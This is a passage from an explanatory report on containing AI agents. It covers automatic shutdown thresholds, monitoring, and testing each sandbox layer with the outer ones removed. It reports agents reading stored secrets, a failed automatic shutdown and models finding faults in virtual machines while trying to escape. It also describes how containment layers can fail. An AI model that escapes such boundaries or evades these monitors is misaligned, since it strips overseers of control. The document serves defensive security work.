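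On 19 July, a 30-minute limit would have required a pause half an hour after the alert, more than two hours before the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets. But a rule helps only if people and software carry it out, and on 20 September OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed.

The SANS and AWS paper recommends automatic circuit breakers that suspend an agent when it crosses a set threshold, without waiting for a person. At the same time, the system would cancel the agent's credentials and sessions, block outgoing connections, disable its tools while preserving its state, and restrict access to data while recording more. OpenAI is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. The Coder executive in TechRadar proposes the order used in the US nuclear industry, with an automatic control first, an on-site operator second, and an outside regulator whose main job is to audit the other two.

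False alarms are the main argument against automatic shutdown. Old programs often contact the internet for harmless reasons, such as checking for updates, so the repair team uses two thresholds. An unexpected connection from inside a virtual machine pauses only that run. A connection from the host itself has no such harmless explanation, so it pauses all 300 runs and cancels their tokens. Pausing a virtual machine preserves its work, so a false alarm causes little harm beyond the delay.

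An engineer outside the research team then has 30 minutes to investigate. Any researcher may stop a run, but restarting one requires approval from both the engineer and the head of security. If nobody responds, the runs stay paused.

The team also needs enough visibility to set these thresholds. Anthropic learned from corporate customers that the virtual machine around Claude Cowork also prevented their security software from monitoring activity inside it. In the repair test, monitoring therefore covers the host, the network and the agent's transcript. SANS and AWS recommend collecting at least 30 days of normal activity before tuning alerts, but the test lasts only a weekend. Simple rules are more practical here because package downloads follow a regular pattern, so GitLab suggests alerting on any departure from it.

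### Test each layer with the outer ones removed

If a test agent starts inside the sandbox and fails to escape, the team learns only about the sandbox, not the layers behind it. To test those layers, the team has to remove the ones an escaping agent would meet first and start the agent where it would be if they had failed. To keep the test from harming anyone, the team puts its own decoy machine where the internet would be.

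| Layer removed | Where the test agent starts | What should still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | On the host, with administrator rights | The network team's block, and the host's lack of cloud rights |
| Protection of the package copy | On the file server, with administrator rights | No route out, and hosts refuse altered packages |
| Secrecy of tokens | In one run, with another run's token | The results store refuses the token |
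| Both network limits | In a run that can reach the decoy machine | The sandbox still holds no private code or live secrets to send |
| Automatic pause | In an ordinary run that triggers an alert | The engineer stops the run within 30 minutes, and its token no longer works |

Since July, OpenAI has had teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. The models found faults in virtual machines and supporting services, which is good evidence that the testing was demanding. CrowdStrike reports that none of its offensive agents has ever escaped. This result is harder to interpret, because an agent stopped by the first layer never tests the rest, and the company notes that some of its seven layers may be inactive in any given experiment.

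Scores on paper can also give false confidence. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy scores a layer's strength at 1 if a program inside the sandbox can ignore the control, and at 3 if the kernel enforces it irreversibly. It treats data theft as addressed when the file, network and credential layers each score at least 2. Yet OpenAI's network boundary, which the Coder executive scored at 2, failed. The executive also notes that nearly all of the taxonomy's 26 product entries are based on documentation, although the project supplies a program for testing a real sandbox.

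The *agent sandbox taxonomy* website recommends finding the gaps in one product and adding others to fill them, because no single product covers everything. Where products overlap, the combined score for that layer is the highest individual score. This is a reasonable way to find gaps, but it does not show whether the products share an administrator, a credential or a flaw. A second network filter with the same score does not raise the combined score, even if it is the one that stops an escaped agent.

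The tests need repeating after any important change. Ziv Karliner, chief executive of the security company Pillar Security, argues in SC Media that a new model, tool, integration or permission should prompt another round, and that teams should check what an agent does when its task is blocked. If the repair team later adds a service that supplies test data for 20 new tasks, the team maps what that service can contact and attacks it from inside before the first run.
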